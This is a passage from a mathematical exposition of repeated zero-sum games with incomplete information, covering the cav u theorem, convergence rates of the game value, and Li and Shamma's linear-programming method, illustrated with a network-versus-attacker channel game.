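Hiding everything until the end is not always best, even with two stages. Suppose that the belief in α is 1/3. The informed player can play Top in α and toss a fair coin between Top and Bottom in β. "α and Top" and "β and Bottom" then both have probability 1/3, so the first stage earns 1/3 against either column. Top has probability 2/3 and moves the belief to 1/2, where the last stage is worth 1/2. Bottom reveals β, which makes the last stage worth 0. The last stage therefore also earns 1/3 on average, and the informed player earns as much per stage as in a one-stage game. Working through all the beliefs in this way shows that *v*_2(*p*) equals *p* up to 1/3 and (1 +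 *p*)/4 from 1/3 to 1/2, and is symmetric about 1/2.

### Why the value is concave

The graph of *v*_2 rises steeply and then less steeply, and falls gently and then more steeply, so it never bends upwards. Every *v_n* and every *v*_λ is *concave* in this way, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs above the graph.

One reason is the splitting lemma. By using a secret draw, the informed player can guarantee the average of the values at any beliefs that average to *p*, so the value at *p* is at least that average.

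Renault proves the same fact from the uninformed player's side. Fix a strategy of the uninformed player. In each state, the informed player's best reply earns some amount, and the overall payoff is the average of these amounts weighted by *p*, which is a straight line in *p*. The uninformed player chooses the strategy whose line is lowest at the actual prior. The value is therefore the minimum of a collection of straight lines, which is always concave. In one stage of Game A, playing Left with probability *z* gives the informed player *z* in α and 1 − *z* in β. The lowest line is *p* (always Left) when *p* is below 1/2, and 1 − *p* (always Right) when it is above.

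Because the new beliefs average to the old one, concavity implies that revealing information can only lower the expected value of the remaining game or leave it unchanged. The informed player therefore has reason to reveal information only when doing so raises the payoff at the present stage.

Renault points out that concavity also implies that the average value per stage never rises as the game gets longer. For two stages, the present payoff is at most *v*_1(*p*), and by concavity so is the expected value of the last stage, so 2*v*_2(*p*) is at most 2*v*_1(*p*). The step from *n* to *n* + 1 stages is similar. By concavity, one of the *n* future stages, valued at their average, is worth at most *v_n*(*p*) in expectation. If *v_n* is never above *v*_{*n*−1}, the present stage and the other *n* − 1 future stages are together worth at most *n* *v_n*(*p*), so the total is at most (*n* + 1) *v_n*(*p*).

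In Game A with a prior of 1/2, solving the recursion for two more steps gives average payoffs of 1/2, 3/8, 1/3 and 9/28 for one to four stages. Tossing the coin until the last stage and then playing greedily is a security strategy with two or three stages, but with four it averages only 5/16, slightly less than 9/28. The three-stage game is worth a total of 1 at every belief from 3/7 to 4/7. With four stages to go, the informed player can therefore make the greedy move with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, which raises the first payoff from 1/4 to 2/7 without reducing the total from the remaining three stages.

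At the first stage of the three-stage game, any probability of the greedy move from 1/2 to 2/3 gives the same total, because what the informed player gains now equals what they lose later. The informed player can break such a tie in any way. In a longer game they could even break one according to the opponent's last column, and the strategy would still be a security strategy, although it would use more of the history than the belief. Sufficiency means that at least one security strategy needs only the state, the stage and the belief.

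### The uninformed player and Bergin's condition

The belief cannot replace the history for the uninformed player, who usually cannot compute it, as Li and Shamma point out. Even knowing the belief would not be enough. In the two-stage version of Game A, the coin toss leaves the belief at 1/2 after either row, so an uninformed player who looked only at the belief would have to use the same mixture of columns after Top as after Bottom. The informed player could then earn 1/2 at each stage by playing greedily, for a total of 1. The security strategy from the last section holds the total to 3/4 only because it mixes the columns differently after Top and Bottom.

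In *Player type distributions as state variables and information revelation in zero sum*, Bergin (1992) showed that posterior beliefs can replace histories in discounted games if the value function is differentiable, which means that its graph has no corners.

The informed player's plan does not need this condition, but Game A suggests why it matters for the opponent. The graph of *v*_1 has a corner at 1/2. At that belief, every mixture of columns is a security strategy in the last stage, because playing Left with probability *z* gives an expected loss of *z* in α and 1 − *z* in β, which averages to 1/2 for any *z*. The losses in each state differ between mixtures, and the uninformed player must use the first row to choose among them. Each security strategy of the uninformed player gives a straight line that touches the graph of the value at the present belief and never goes below it. Many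 such lines exist at a corner, but only one exists where the graph is smooth, so there the belief alone determines the strategy's expected loss in each state.

Corners occur in discounted games too. In Game A with λ = 4/5, the uninformed player can play Left with probability 3/4 at first, then Right forever after Top and Left forever after Bottom. With this strategy, the uninformed player loses at most 3/5 in α and 1/5 in β. The mirror-image strategy, which starts with Left with probability 1/4, limits the loss to 1/5 in α and 3/5 in β. Each strategy's bound on the expected loss is a line when plotted against the belief. Both bounds equal 2/5 at belief 1/2, which is what the informed player gets there by playing greedily, so the value at 1/2 is 2/5. At every other belief, the value lies on or below both lines. Since the lines have opposite slopes, the graph of the value has a corner at 1/2.

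Bergin also used the value of information in the one-stage game to characterize the points at which the belief can settle. A natural measure of that value is *v*_1(*p*) − *u*(*p*), where *u*(*p*) is what the informed player can guarantee in one stage if they ignore the state.

In Game A, *u*(*p*) is *p*(1 − *p*), so at belief 1/2 information is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. An informed player who tossed a fair coin forever would earn 1/4 in the discounted game. Suppose that they instead make the greedy move with probability 1/2 + *e* at the first stage only, and ignore the state from then on. The first stage now earns 1/4 + *e*/2. The belief moves to 1/2 + *e* or 1/2 − *e*, where ignoring the state earns 1/4 − *e*² per stage. The total is

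1/4 + λ*e*/2 − (1 − λ)*e*².

For small *e*, the gain is larger than the loss, however small λ is. With λ = 1/2, choosing *e* = 1/4 gives 9/32, while the coin and the greedy strategy each give 1/4. A similar tilt helps at every belief strictly between 0 and 1. If the belief stayed at such a point, the informed player could do better by tilting, so under a security strategy in the discounted game the belief must eventually approach 0 or 1. Even a very patient informed player eventually reveals the state in Game A, though slowly, because the best tilt shrinks with λ.

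In Game C, the belief can stop short of certainty. The Middle column gives the informed player 0 in α and 4 in β whichever row they choose. When the belief in α is 3/4, Middle holds them to an expected 1 per stage, which they can already earn by playing Top in both states. Information has no value in the one-stage game at that belief, so the informed player has no reason to reveal more.

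## How much to reveal in a long game

The recursive formula works for any fixed number of stages, but the informed player has to work backward through all of them and may not know how many there are. Aumann and Maschler found a shorter method for long games that uses only *u*(*p*), the amount the informed player can guarantee in one stage while ignoring the state. With this method, the informed player decides at the start how much to reveal over the whole game.

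### The procedure

An informed player who ignores the state at belief *p* is in effect playing one known matrix, the average

*M*(*p*) = sum over *k* of *p^k* *M^k*.

The value of this matrix is *u*(*p*). If the informed player draws a row independently at each stage from an optimal mixed move, they earn at least *u*(*p*) per stage on average and leave the belief unchanged.

With two states, the graph of *u* against the belief shows whether the informed player gains by revealing information. A string stretched tightly over the graph traces cav *u*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. At a belief where the string touches the graph, the informed player should reveal nothing. Elsewhere, the string runs straight between two beliefs at which it does touch, and the informed player should split the current belief *p* into those two and ignore the state from then on. The payoff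 is the weighted average of *u* at those two beliefs, which is the height of the string at *p*. With more than two states, the string becomes a sheet, and the split may need as many beliefs as there are states.

Economists use the same construction in *Bayesian persuasion*, where a sender commits to a rule for sending signals and a receiver acts on the resulting belief. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* states their result in the notation used here. If *u*(*p*) is the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on belief *p*, then the sender's best expected payoff at prior *p* is cav *u*(*p*). Suppose the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, and the prior is 3/10. The prosecutor should split the prior into beliefs 0 and 1/2, so that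 the judge convicts with probability 3/5.

### The three games

In Game A, the averaged matrix has *p* at Top-Left, 1 − *p* at Bottom-Right and 0 elsewhere. Playing Top with probability 1 − *p* earns *p*(1 − *p*) against either column, and no other mixture guarantees as much, so *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). This function is concave, so it equals its concave envelope, and the informed player should reveal nothing at any prior. At *p* = 1/2, tossing a fair coin between Top and Bottom earns 1/4.

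Game B reverses the signs, so *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). This function is negative between its zeros at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, so its concave envelope is 0 everywhere and touches the graph only at those two points. The informed player should reveal the state completely, which moves the belief to 0 or 1 and earns 0.

In Game C, the payoff is 4*p* against Left and 4(1 − *p*) against Middle, whichever row the informed player chooses. Against Right, it is 4*p* − 2 for Top and 2 − 4*p* for Bottom, so Top is the better row when *p* is above 1/2 and Bottom is better when *p* is below 1/2. For each *p*, *u* is the smallest of the better row's three payoffs.

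| Belief in α | Left | Middle | Right against Top | Right against Bottom | *u* | cav *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The graph of *u* is shaped like an M, with peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4. The string rises to the left peak, runs flat to the right one and then comes down. At the prior 1/2, the informed player should therefore use the split into 1/4 and 3/4 described earlier, which earns 1.

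How much to reveal depends on the prior. If α has probability 3/8, the targets are still 1/4 and 3/4, but the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. By the splitting formula, the informed player should choose Top with probability 1/2 in α and 1/10 in β, and repeat the chosen row forever. If α has probability 1/10, the string lies on the graph, so the informed player should play Bottom forever in both states, which guarantees 4/10.

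### Why no strategy does much better

The informed player can guarantee cav *u*(*p*) in a game of any length, so *v_n*(*p*) is at least cav *u*(*p*) for every *n*. A player who ignores the state guarantees *u* at the current belief. If the player first splits the belief and then ignores the state, the guarantee is the average of *u* over the split's targets, and cav *u*(*p*) is the largest such average.

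The splitting strategy earns this much in expectation at every stage, so the informed player doesn't need to know the length of the game or the weights of its stages. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) studies players who are unsure how heavily to weigh later payoffs. It proves that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has strategies that are nearly optimal for all similar weightings at once, but players may have to adapt them to the history of play. With the splitting strategy, the informed player has to remember only the result of one draw.

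For the upper bound, Renault fixes any strategy of the informed player and lets a Bayesian opponent reply to it. At each stage, the opponent plays an optimal mixed move in the averaged matrix for the current belief *p_t*. If the informed player mixed the rows in the same way in every state, they would earn at most *u*(*p_t*) at that stage. They can earn more only by mixing differently in different states. The extra payoff is at most *M* times the average distance between the mixture in each state and the overall mixture, where *M* is the largest absolute payoff and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all rows.

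This average distance equals the expected change in the belief. After row *s*, the probability of state *k* changes by *p^k* *x^k*(*s*)/*P*(*s*) − *p^k*. Multiplied by *P*(*s*), the probability of the row, this change becomes *p^k*(*x^k*(*s*) − *P*(*s*)), the difference between the two mixtures weighted by the probability of the state. The sum of the absolute values over all rows and states is therefore both the expected change and the average distance. In the earlier example, where the informed player in Game A makes the greedy move with probability 3/4, both are 1/2. So the more the informed player's moves depend on the state, the more they reveal about it.

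The expected payoff of a stage is now at most the expected value of *u*(*p_t*) plus *M* times the expected change in the belief. Since *u* is never above cav *u*, and the beliefs average to the prior, concavity keeps the expected value of *u*(*p_t*) at or below cav *u*(*p*). The changes are small in total because, as shown earlier, the expected sum of the squared changes in the probability of state *k* is at most *p^k*(1 − *p^k*). For a given sum of squares, *n* changes have the largest sum when they are all equal, so their expected sum is at most √(*n* *p^k*(1 − *p^k*)). Adding over the states and dividing by *n* gives

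*v_n*(*p*) ≤ cav *u*(*p*) + (*M*/√*n*) × (sum over *k* of √(*p^k*(1 − *p^k*))).

With two equally likely states, the sum is 1. In Game A, *M* is 1, so the value of a 100-stage game is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.

The same argument works for the discounted game, with √(λ/(2 − λ)) in place of 1/√*n*. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* gives a bound of the same order, √λ, and credits Sorin with a proof that the discounted value falls as the players become more patient.

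In the infinitely repeated game, the uninformed player can hold the average payoff near *v_n*(*p*) by playing a security strategy for the *n*-stage game and restarting it every *n* stages. With a large enough *n*, *v_n*(*p*) is as close to cav *u*(*p*) as they like. Both players can therefore guarantee cav *u*(*p*), so it is the value of the infinitely repeated game, a result called the cav *u* theorem.

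### How fast the advantage shrinks

By the bound, the informed player's advantage over cav *u* shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. In many games it shrinks much faster. In Game B it is zero for every *n*, because the informed player can guarantee 0 but no more.

In Game C with an even prior, the one-stage game is worth 2, but every longer game is worth 1 per stage. Suppose the game has two stages and the informed player starts by playing Top with probability *x* in α and Bottom with probability *y* in β. If *x* + *y* is at least 1, the opponent's best column at the first stage is Right, which gives a payoff of 2(*x* + *y* − 1). The last stage is worth four times the probability of the less likely state, or 2(2 − *x* − *y*) on average. The two amounts add up to 2, so revealing more only moves payoff from the last stage to the first. If *x* + *y* is below 1, the total is smaller. Hence *v*_2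 = 1, which equals cav *u*. Since *v_n* never rises with *n* and never falls below cav *u*, it stays at 1.

In Game A, the advantage shrinks like (log *n*)/*n*. Suppose the belief is 1/2 and *m* stages remain after this one. If the informed player tilts the coin by *e* towards the greedy move, as in the discounted game, they gain *e*/2 at once and lose *e*² at each later stage. The best tilt is *e* = 1/(4*m*), for a net gain of 1/(16*m*). These tilts are so small that the belief stays close to 1/2 until the last few stages, so the informed player gets nearly all of these gains. Over *n* stages, the gains add up to about (ln *n*)/16, or (ln *n*)/(16*n*) per stage.

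No strategy improves on this by more than a constant in total. Let *T* be the overall probability of Top, and let *D* be the amount by which the probability of "α and Top" exceeds *pT*. The informed player's expected payoff is *pT* + *D* against Left and (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*) + *D* against Right. The opponent can therefore hold the stage payoff to *p*(1 − *p*) + *D* by playing Left with probability 1 − *p* and Right with probability *p*. The expected squared change in the belief is *D*²/(*T*(1 − *T*)), which is at least 4*D*². On average, *p*(1 − *p*) falls by the same amount, and this reduction applies to each of the *m* later stages. The stage therefore adds at most *D* − 4*mD*² to the advantage, and this is never more than 1/(16*m*). The last stage adds at most 1/4.

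The slowest case comes from a game that Shmuel Zamir devised. Zamir showed, in *On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information*, that some games keep an advantage of at least a constant over √*n*, so Aumann and Maschler's bound has the right order. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, gives the matrices:

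| Informed player's move | Payoffs in state α (Left, Right) | Payoffs in state β (Left, Right) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Bottom | −3, 1 | −2, 2 |

Here *u* is 0 at every belief. The informed player can guarantee 0 by tossing a coin between the rows, and the opponent can hold the payoff to 0 by playing Left with probability (2 − *p*)/4. Unlike in Game A, a change in the belief therefore doesn't reduce what the informed player can guarantee later. But the opponent's best mixture depends on *p*, so the informed player can gain whenever the opponent's belief is out of date. If Top and Bottom are equally likely overall and Top is the likelier row in α, the informed player's expected payoff in the stage equals the amount by which the row moves the belief in α, whichever column the opponent plays.

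An informed player facing an odd number *n* of stages can use this by picking at random, in α, one of the sequences of *n* rows with more Tops than Bottoms, and in β, one with more Bottoms. The opponent then finds every sequence equally likely and can infer the state only by guessing which row will have the majority. A row changes the majority only if the other *n* − 1 split evenly, so at each stage the player earns, on average, half the probability that *n* − 1 coin tosses split evenly. This is 1/2 with one stage, 1/4 with three and about 0.04 with 101.

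When there are many tosses, the normal distribution approximates the probability of an even split, and the payoff per stage is close to 0.4/√*n*. Mertens and Zamir (1976) proved in *The normal distribution and repeated games* that √*n* times the value tends to the height of the standard normal curve at the point with area *p* to its left. At *p* = 1/2 this height is 0.399, so in a long game no strategy does noticeably better than the majority strategy.

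*Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* traces the normal curve to the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many small random steps are approximately normal. In Mertens and Zamir (1995), *Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution*, the same curve appears in the 1/√*n* term of every game with two states, two rows and two columns, multiplied by a coefficient that may be zero, as it is in Games A and B.

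The table compares the four games at a prior of 1/2.

| Game | cav *u* | Advantage over cav *u* with *n* stages | With 100 stages | General bound with 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | about (ln *n*)/(16*n*) | below 0.006 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | none | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | none from *n* = 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Zamir's | 0 | about 0.4/√*n* | about 0.04 | 0.3 |

The bound on the informed player's advantage also depends on the number of states, *d*. Mertens and Zamir's bound is *M*√((*d* − 1)/*n*). With 1,000 states and 100 stages it equals 3.2*M*, which is useless because two payoffs can differ by at most 2*M*. Neyman's 2012 bound, *M*√(2 ln *d*/*n*), gives 0.37*M*. He measures the opponent's remaining uncertainty by its entropy, which starts at no more than ln *d*, and shows that a large expected change in the belief requires a large drop in entropy. With infinitely many states, the entropy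 may be infinite, and *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (Sandomirskiy, 2012) gives priors for which the advantage shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*.

The gap between the value of the *n*-stage game and its long-run limit can shrink more slowly than 1/√*n* when the players see only signals about each other's moves. Mertens (1998), in *The speed of convergence in repeated games with incomplete information*, puts the worst case at about the cube root of (ln *n*)/*n*. With 1,000 stages this is roughly 0.19, compared with 0.03 for 1/√*n*.

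### When the informed player moves first

The informed player's advantage over cav *u* comes from simultaneous moves. Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1973 that if the informed player moves first at each stage and the opponent sees the row before choosing a column, *v_n* equals cav *u* for every *n*, where *u* is defined for the game with this order of moves. After seeing row *s*, the opponent updates the belief to *p_s* and picks the best column against that row, so the expected stage payoff is at most *u*(*p_s*). The new beliefs average to the old one, so the expected payoff of each stage is at most cav *u*(*p*), and the splitting strategy still guarantees that much.

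If the informed player moves first in Game A, the opponent answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so *u* is 0 at every belief and the game is worth 0 at every length. In Game C, the informed player has a best row that does not need hiding, so moving first leaves *u* the same as with simultaneous moves. However, it lowers the value of one stage with an even prior from 2 to 1.

Sorin's *A Note on the Value of Zero-Sum Sequential Repeated Games* studies games in which the players move in turn and both have private information. In these games, *v_n* can differ from its limit, but by at most a constant divided by *n*.

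### Computing cav *u*

With two states, the informed player can find the split from a graph. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) gave the first algorithm for any number of states. The algorithm computes target beliefs *q_s* and weights *w_s* that maximize the weighted average of *u*(*q_s*), subject to the weighted average of the targets equaling the prior.

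The problem is not *convex*, because the average of two permitted solutions may not be permitted. Suppose the prior is 1/2. One solution sends the belief to 1 with weight 1/3 after signal 1 and to 1/4 with weight 2/3 after signal 2. Another swaps the signals. Averaging the two gives each signal a weight of 1/2 and a target of 5/8, so the average belief is 5/8 instead of 1/2. The average can fail in this way because the condition that beliefs average to the prior multiplies unknown weights by unknown targets. In a convex problem, local improvements lead towards the best solution, but here a search can stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. The function *u* is also difficult to work with because it has no simple formula, and computing each value requires solving a linear program (maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints).

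Gilpin and Sandholm avoid both difficulties by fixing the possible targets in advance. They use a grid of beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/*C*, and compute *u* at each grid point by linear programming. This leaves only the weights unknown, and one more linear program finds the best ones. The informed player uses the splitting formula to draw a grid point, with probabilities that depend on the state, then plays the optimal mixed move for that point's averaged matrix forever.

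In Game C with an even prior, a grid of tenths gives 0.8 because it misses the peaks at 1/4 and 3/4, while a grid of quarters or hundredths gives exactly 1. The paper's error proof has a gap, because moving each ideal target to the nearest grid point can shift the average belief away from the prior. Splitting each target's weight among the surrounding grid points fixes the proof, but with many states the grid has to be finer than the paper's formula suggests.

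The number of grid points limits the method. With *C* = 100, there are 5,151 points for three states, about 4.6 million for five and over four trillion for ten. For a fixed number of states, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of moves and the accuracy. Gilpin and Sandholm point out that linear programming may be unable to give an exact answer. Aumann and Maschler gave a game in which the only optimal play uses irrational probabilities, but a linear program with rational data always has a rational solution.

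### Payoffs other than the average

Castellon Koltun and colleagues extend half of the cav *u* theorem to *tail-measurable* payoffs, which do not change when finitely many moves do. They define *u*(*p*) as the value of the whole game when neither player knows the state, and prove that the most the informed player can guarantee is cav *u*(*p*). The informed player gains nothing by revealing information gradually rather than all at once, because the opponent could wait until the last revelation before starting to play well, and the stages spent waiting would not affect the payoff. Discounted payoffs are not tail-measurable, which is why a small tilt at the first stage helps the informed player in the discounted version of Game A.

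The uninformed player's half of the theorem fails in a game with two equally likely states where the players take turns choosing Left or Right. The informed player's payoff depends only on who plays Left infinitely often.

| Play in the long run | State α | State β |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent plays Left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Only the informed player plays Left infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
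| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

If neither player knows the state, the game is worth 0 when α has probability 1/2 or 2/3, and 1 when α has probability 0. Starting from a prior of 1/2, the informed player can reveal β half the time when it is true. The uninformed player's belief in α then becomes 0 with probability 1/4 and 2/3 with probability 3/4, which guarantees the informed player 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4. By the theorem, no strategy guarantees more.

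The opponent, however, cannot hold the payoff below 1/2. Take any strategy of the opponent, and let *q* be the probability that the opponent plays Left infinitely often when the informed player always plays Right. An informed player who knows this strategy can play Right long enough to tell from the history, almost with certainty, whether the opponent will keep returning to Left. In α, they play Right forever and earn −*q* on average. In β, if the opponent will keep returning to Left, they keep playing Right and earn 2. Otherwise they switch to Left forever and earn at least 1. The average over the two states is at least (−*q* + 2*q* + 1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2, up to an arbitrarily small error.

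The maximizer can thus guarantee at most 1/4, and the minimizer cannot guarantee less than 1/2, so the game has no value. Whichever player must commit to a strategy first does worse. The gap remains if the payoff depends on whether a player chooses Left more than a tenth of the time, so a game can lack a value even when its payoff does not depend on vanishingly rare moves. Castellon Koltun and colleagues leave open which long-run payoffs, besides the average, ensure that a value exists.

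## Computing the strategy by linear programming

The informed player can solve the recursive formula by hand in the two-stage version of Game A. In larger games the formula is awkward to use, because each step needs the value of the remaining game at every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Li and Shamma instead solve all the stages with a single linear program. Beliefs do not appear in the program, but the informed player can calculate them from its solution.

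### Whole sequences as unknowns

Using the informed player's mixing probabilities after each history as the unknowns does not give a linear program, because the expected payoff contains products of them. For example, in state α, the probability of playing Top twice is the probability of Top at the first stage times the probability of Top after Top.

Li and Shamma instead use the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. For each state *k* and each sequence *h* of the informed player's own moves, let *Q^k*(*h*) be the probability that the strategy produces *h* when the state is *k*. The idea comes from the *sequence form*, a general method for games with several moves, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel published in 1996.

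The numbers *Q^k*(*h*) describe a strategy if none is negative, the empty sequence has probability 1, and the probability of each sequence equals the total probability of the sequences that extend it by one move. In Game A, the probability of Top must equal the probability of Top-Top plus that of Top-Bottom. These conditions are all linear. Under this strategy, the informed player plays row *a* after *h* with probability *Q^k*(*h*, *a*) / *Q^k*(*h*), where (*h*, *a*) means *h* followed by *a*.

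The sequence form normally records both players' moves. Li and Shamma leave out the uninformed player's moves, the columns, because the informed player has a security strategy that ignores them. The sequence form also assumes that players remember their own moves, and this omission breaks that assumption because the uninformed player no longer reacts to the columns they have played. The method still works because a column affects only the payoff of its own stage. The total payoff is therefore a sum with one term for each history, and each term contains only one of the uninformed player's mixtures.

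### The program

Suppose that the informed player has made the moves *h* and the opponent now picks column *b*. The expected payoff of this stage, multiplied by the probability of reaching *h*, is

*R*(*h*, *b*) = sum over *k* and *a* of *p^k* *Q^k*(*h*, *a*) *M^k*(*a*, *b*).

A Bayesian opponent picks the column with the smallest *R*(*h*, *b*) after every *h*, so the strategy guarantees the sum of these minima. A minimum is not linear, but an extra unknown *L*(*h*) for each history can take its place. The program for *n* stages is then:

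maximize the sum of *L*(*h*) over all histories *h* of fewer than *n* moves, subject to

- *L*(*h*) ≤ *R*(*h*, *b*) for every history *h* and every column *b*;
- *Q^k*(empty sequence) = 1 for every state *k*;
- sum over *a* of *Q^k*(*h*, *a*) = *Q^k*(*h*) for every *k* and *h*;
- *Q^k*(*h*) ≥ 0 for every *k* and *h*.

At the maximum, each *L*(*h*) equals the smallest *R*(*h*, *b*), because otherwise a larger *L*(*h*) would raise the total.

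Li and Shamma prove by induction on the number of stages that the maximum equals the value of the game, with payoffs summed over the stages. The induction uses the recursive formula, in which the probability of reaching each new belief cancels the denominator in Bayes's rule. The program therefore needs only the products *p^k* *Q^k*(*h*), which are linear in the unknowns. To find the belief after the moves *h*, the informed player divides each product by the sum of the products over the states.

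In the two-stage version of Game A, the program has twelve sequence probabilities and three *L*'s. In its solution, Top-Top and Bottom-Top each have probability 1/2 in α, and Top-Bottom and Bottom-Bottom each have probability 1/2 in β. Each *L* equals 1/4, so the total is 3/4, matching the hand calculation.

### A network and an attacker

Li and Shamma's main example is a network that sends data over one of two channels at each stage. One channel has capacity 3 and the other capacity 1, and only the network knows which is which. An attacker considers both cases equally likely. At each stage, the attacker either blocks one channel, which lowers its payoff by 1, or just watches.

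The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's cost counts as a gain for the network. The payoffs to the network are as follows.

| Network uses | Attacker blocks the high-capacity channel | Attacker blocks the low-capacity channel | Attacker watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-capacity channel | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Low-capacity channel | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For three stages, the program gives the network a total of 46/7 (about 6.57). The network's security strategy appears below, where "channel 1 high" means that channel 1 has the high capacity.

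| Channels used so far | Belief that channel 1 is high | Probability of using channel 1 if it is high | Probability of using channel 1 if it is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 9/14 (0.64) | 5/14 (0.36) |
| 1 | 9/14 | 5/9 (0.56) | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5/14 | 4/5 | 4/9 (0.44) |
| 1, 1 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 or 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 3/5 |

The network uses the high-capacity channel at the first stage with probability 0.64. Always using it would earn 5/2 at that stage but would show the attacker which channel to block. The network could then guarantee only 5/3 per stage, by using the high-capacity channel a third of the time.

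Revealing more stops being worthwhile once the probability of using the high-capacity channel reaches 9/14. The first-stage payoff is 3/2 plus this probability, so raising the probability by 0.01 adds 0.01 to that payoff. The same increase lowers the network's payoff over the last two stages by only 0.005 when the probability is below 9/14, but by about 0.011 when it is above.

Simpler strategies do slightly worse.

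| Strategy | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the high-capacity channel at stage 1, then play as well as possible | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.83 |
| Ignore the state throughout | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Ignore the state twice, then use the high-capacity channel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| Security strategy | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 6.57 |

Unlike in Game A, the greedy move isn't always best at the last stage. If the network has used channel 1 twice, the attacker believes with probability 5/6 that it is the high-capacity channel. A network that always used its high-capacity channel would then earn only 1.5, because the attacker would block channel 1. If the network instead uses channel 1 with probability 2/5 when it is the high-capacity channel, it earns 2 whatever the attacker does.

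Histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same play. After the network has used each channel once, in either order, the belief is back at 1/2 and the network plays the same way. The program has separate unknowns for every history, so it does not impose this. When several strategies are optimal, its solution may therefore play differently after two histories with the same belief and still be optimal.

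Li and Shamma ran the three-stage game 5,000 times, with the network and the attacker both using their computed security strategies, and the network's average total was 6.58. These runs check the arithmetic, but the guarantee covers every possible attacker, so it depends on the proof that the program is correct.

### The size of the program

The program for the network has 35 unknowns, made up of 28 sequence probabilities and seven *L*'s. It has 65 constraints. Of these, 21 compare an *L* with a column, 14 make the sequence probabilities add up, 28 rule out negative probabilities and two fix the probability of the empty sequence.

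Adding a third state would add 14 sequence probabilities, and giving the attacker a fourth move would add seven constraints. Li and Shamma's program therefore grows only linearly with the number of states and columns. For a fixed number of stages, it grows polynomially with the number of rows.

Leaving the attacker's moves out of the network's sequences reduces the program from 215 unknowns to 35, even in this small game. The reduction grows with every stage, because the number of histories doubles at each stage instead of multiplying by six.

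The program still grows exponentially with the number of stages. With two states and two rows, it has 5(2^*n* − 1) unknowns for *n* stages, which is 5,115 for ten stages, about 5.2 million for twenty and over five billion for thirty. A standard solver handles ten stages easily, but not thirty.

To save memory, the informed player can keep only the belief and, at each stage, solve a program for the remaining stages with that belief as the prior. This guarantees the same total payoff, but the first program is as large as before.

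### The prior on the right-hand side

An earlier program, from Ponssard and Sorin's *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, avoids multiplying the unknowns by the prior. Its unknowns are the joint probabilities of a state and a move. In the sequence program, this means replacing *p^k* *Q^k*(*h*) with a single unknown. The prior then appears only in the condition that the joint probability of state *k* and the empty sequence is *p^k*. When the belief changes, the informed player needs to change only these numbers in the program.

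Ponssard and Sorin use this form to prove that the value of a finite game is *piecewise linear* in the prior, so with two states its graph consists of finitely many straight segments. One stage of the network game is worth 5/3 if the attacker is certain which channel is high, 2 if the belief is 1/6 or 5/6, and 5/2 if it is 1/2. Straight lines between these five points give the value at every other belief, so the network needs to solve the game only at these five beliefs.

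The property holds for every finite number of stages, but it can fail in the limit. In Game A, *v*_1 and *v*_2 have straight segments, while the long-run value *p*(1 − *p*) is curved. A linear program that covers finitely many stages can approximate the long-run value but cannot match it at every belief.

Ponssard and Sorin's linear program is more general than Li and Shamma's because it lets both players have private information. It is also much larger for repeated games, because it treats each complete plan for the rest of the game as a single move. In the three-stage network game, the network has 8,192 such plans in each state if it can react to the attacker's moves, and the attacker has 2,187. There are far fewer sequences, because many plans share the same opening moves.

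### Games with an explicit solution

For a few classes of games, a formula gives the solution for any number of stages, so the informed player needs no linear program. Domansky and Kreps (1994), in *"Eventually Revealing" Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, solve all finitely repeated games with two states and two moves for each player in which *u*(*p*) is a straight line. They build on an approach from Heuer's *Optimal Strategies for the Uninformed Player* (1991).

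Zamir's game belongs to this class because *u* is 0 at every belief, but Games A and B do not because their *u* is curved. When *u* is straight, revealing the state does not hurt the informed player in the long run, so the player only has to work out how to gain from revealing it during play.

The majority strategy for Zamir's game depends on the number of Tops in a sequence of coin tosses, which follows a binomial distribution. With more than two possible moves, the counts follow a multinomial distribution. *Repeated games and multinomial distributions* (1995) uses the multinomial distribution to solve a class of games with any number of states and a symmetric structure. The central limit theorem then gives the long-run behaviour, as it does in Zamir's game.

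These classes are narrow. Changing a single payoff can make *u* curved, and then the formulas no longer apply. The linear program works for any payoff matrices.

### Discounted games: plan ahead, play one move, plan again

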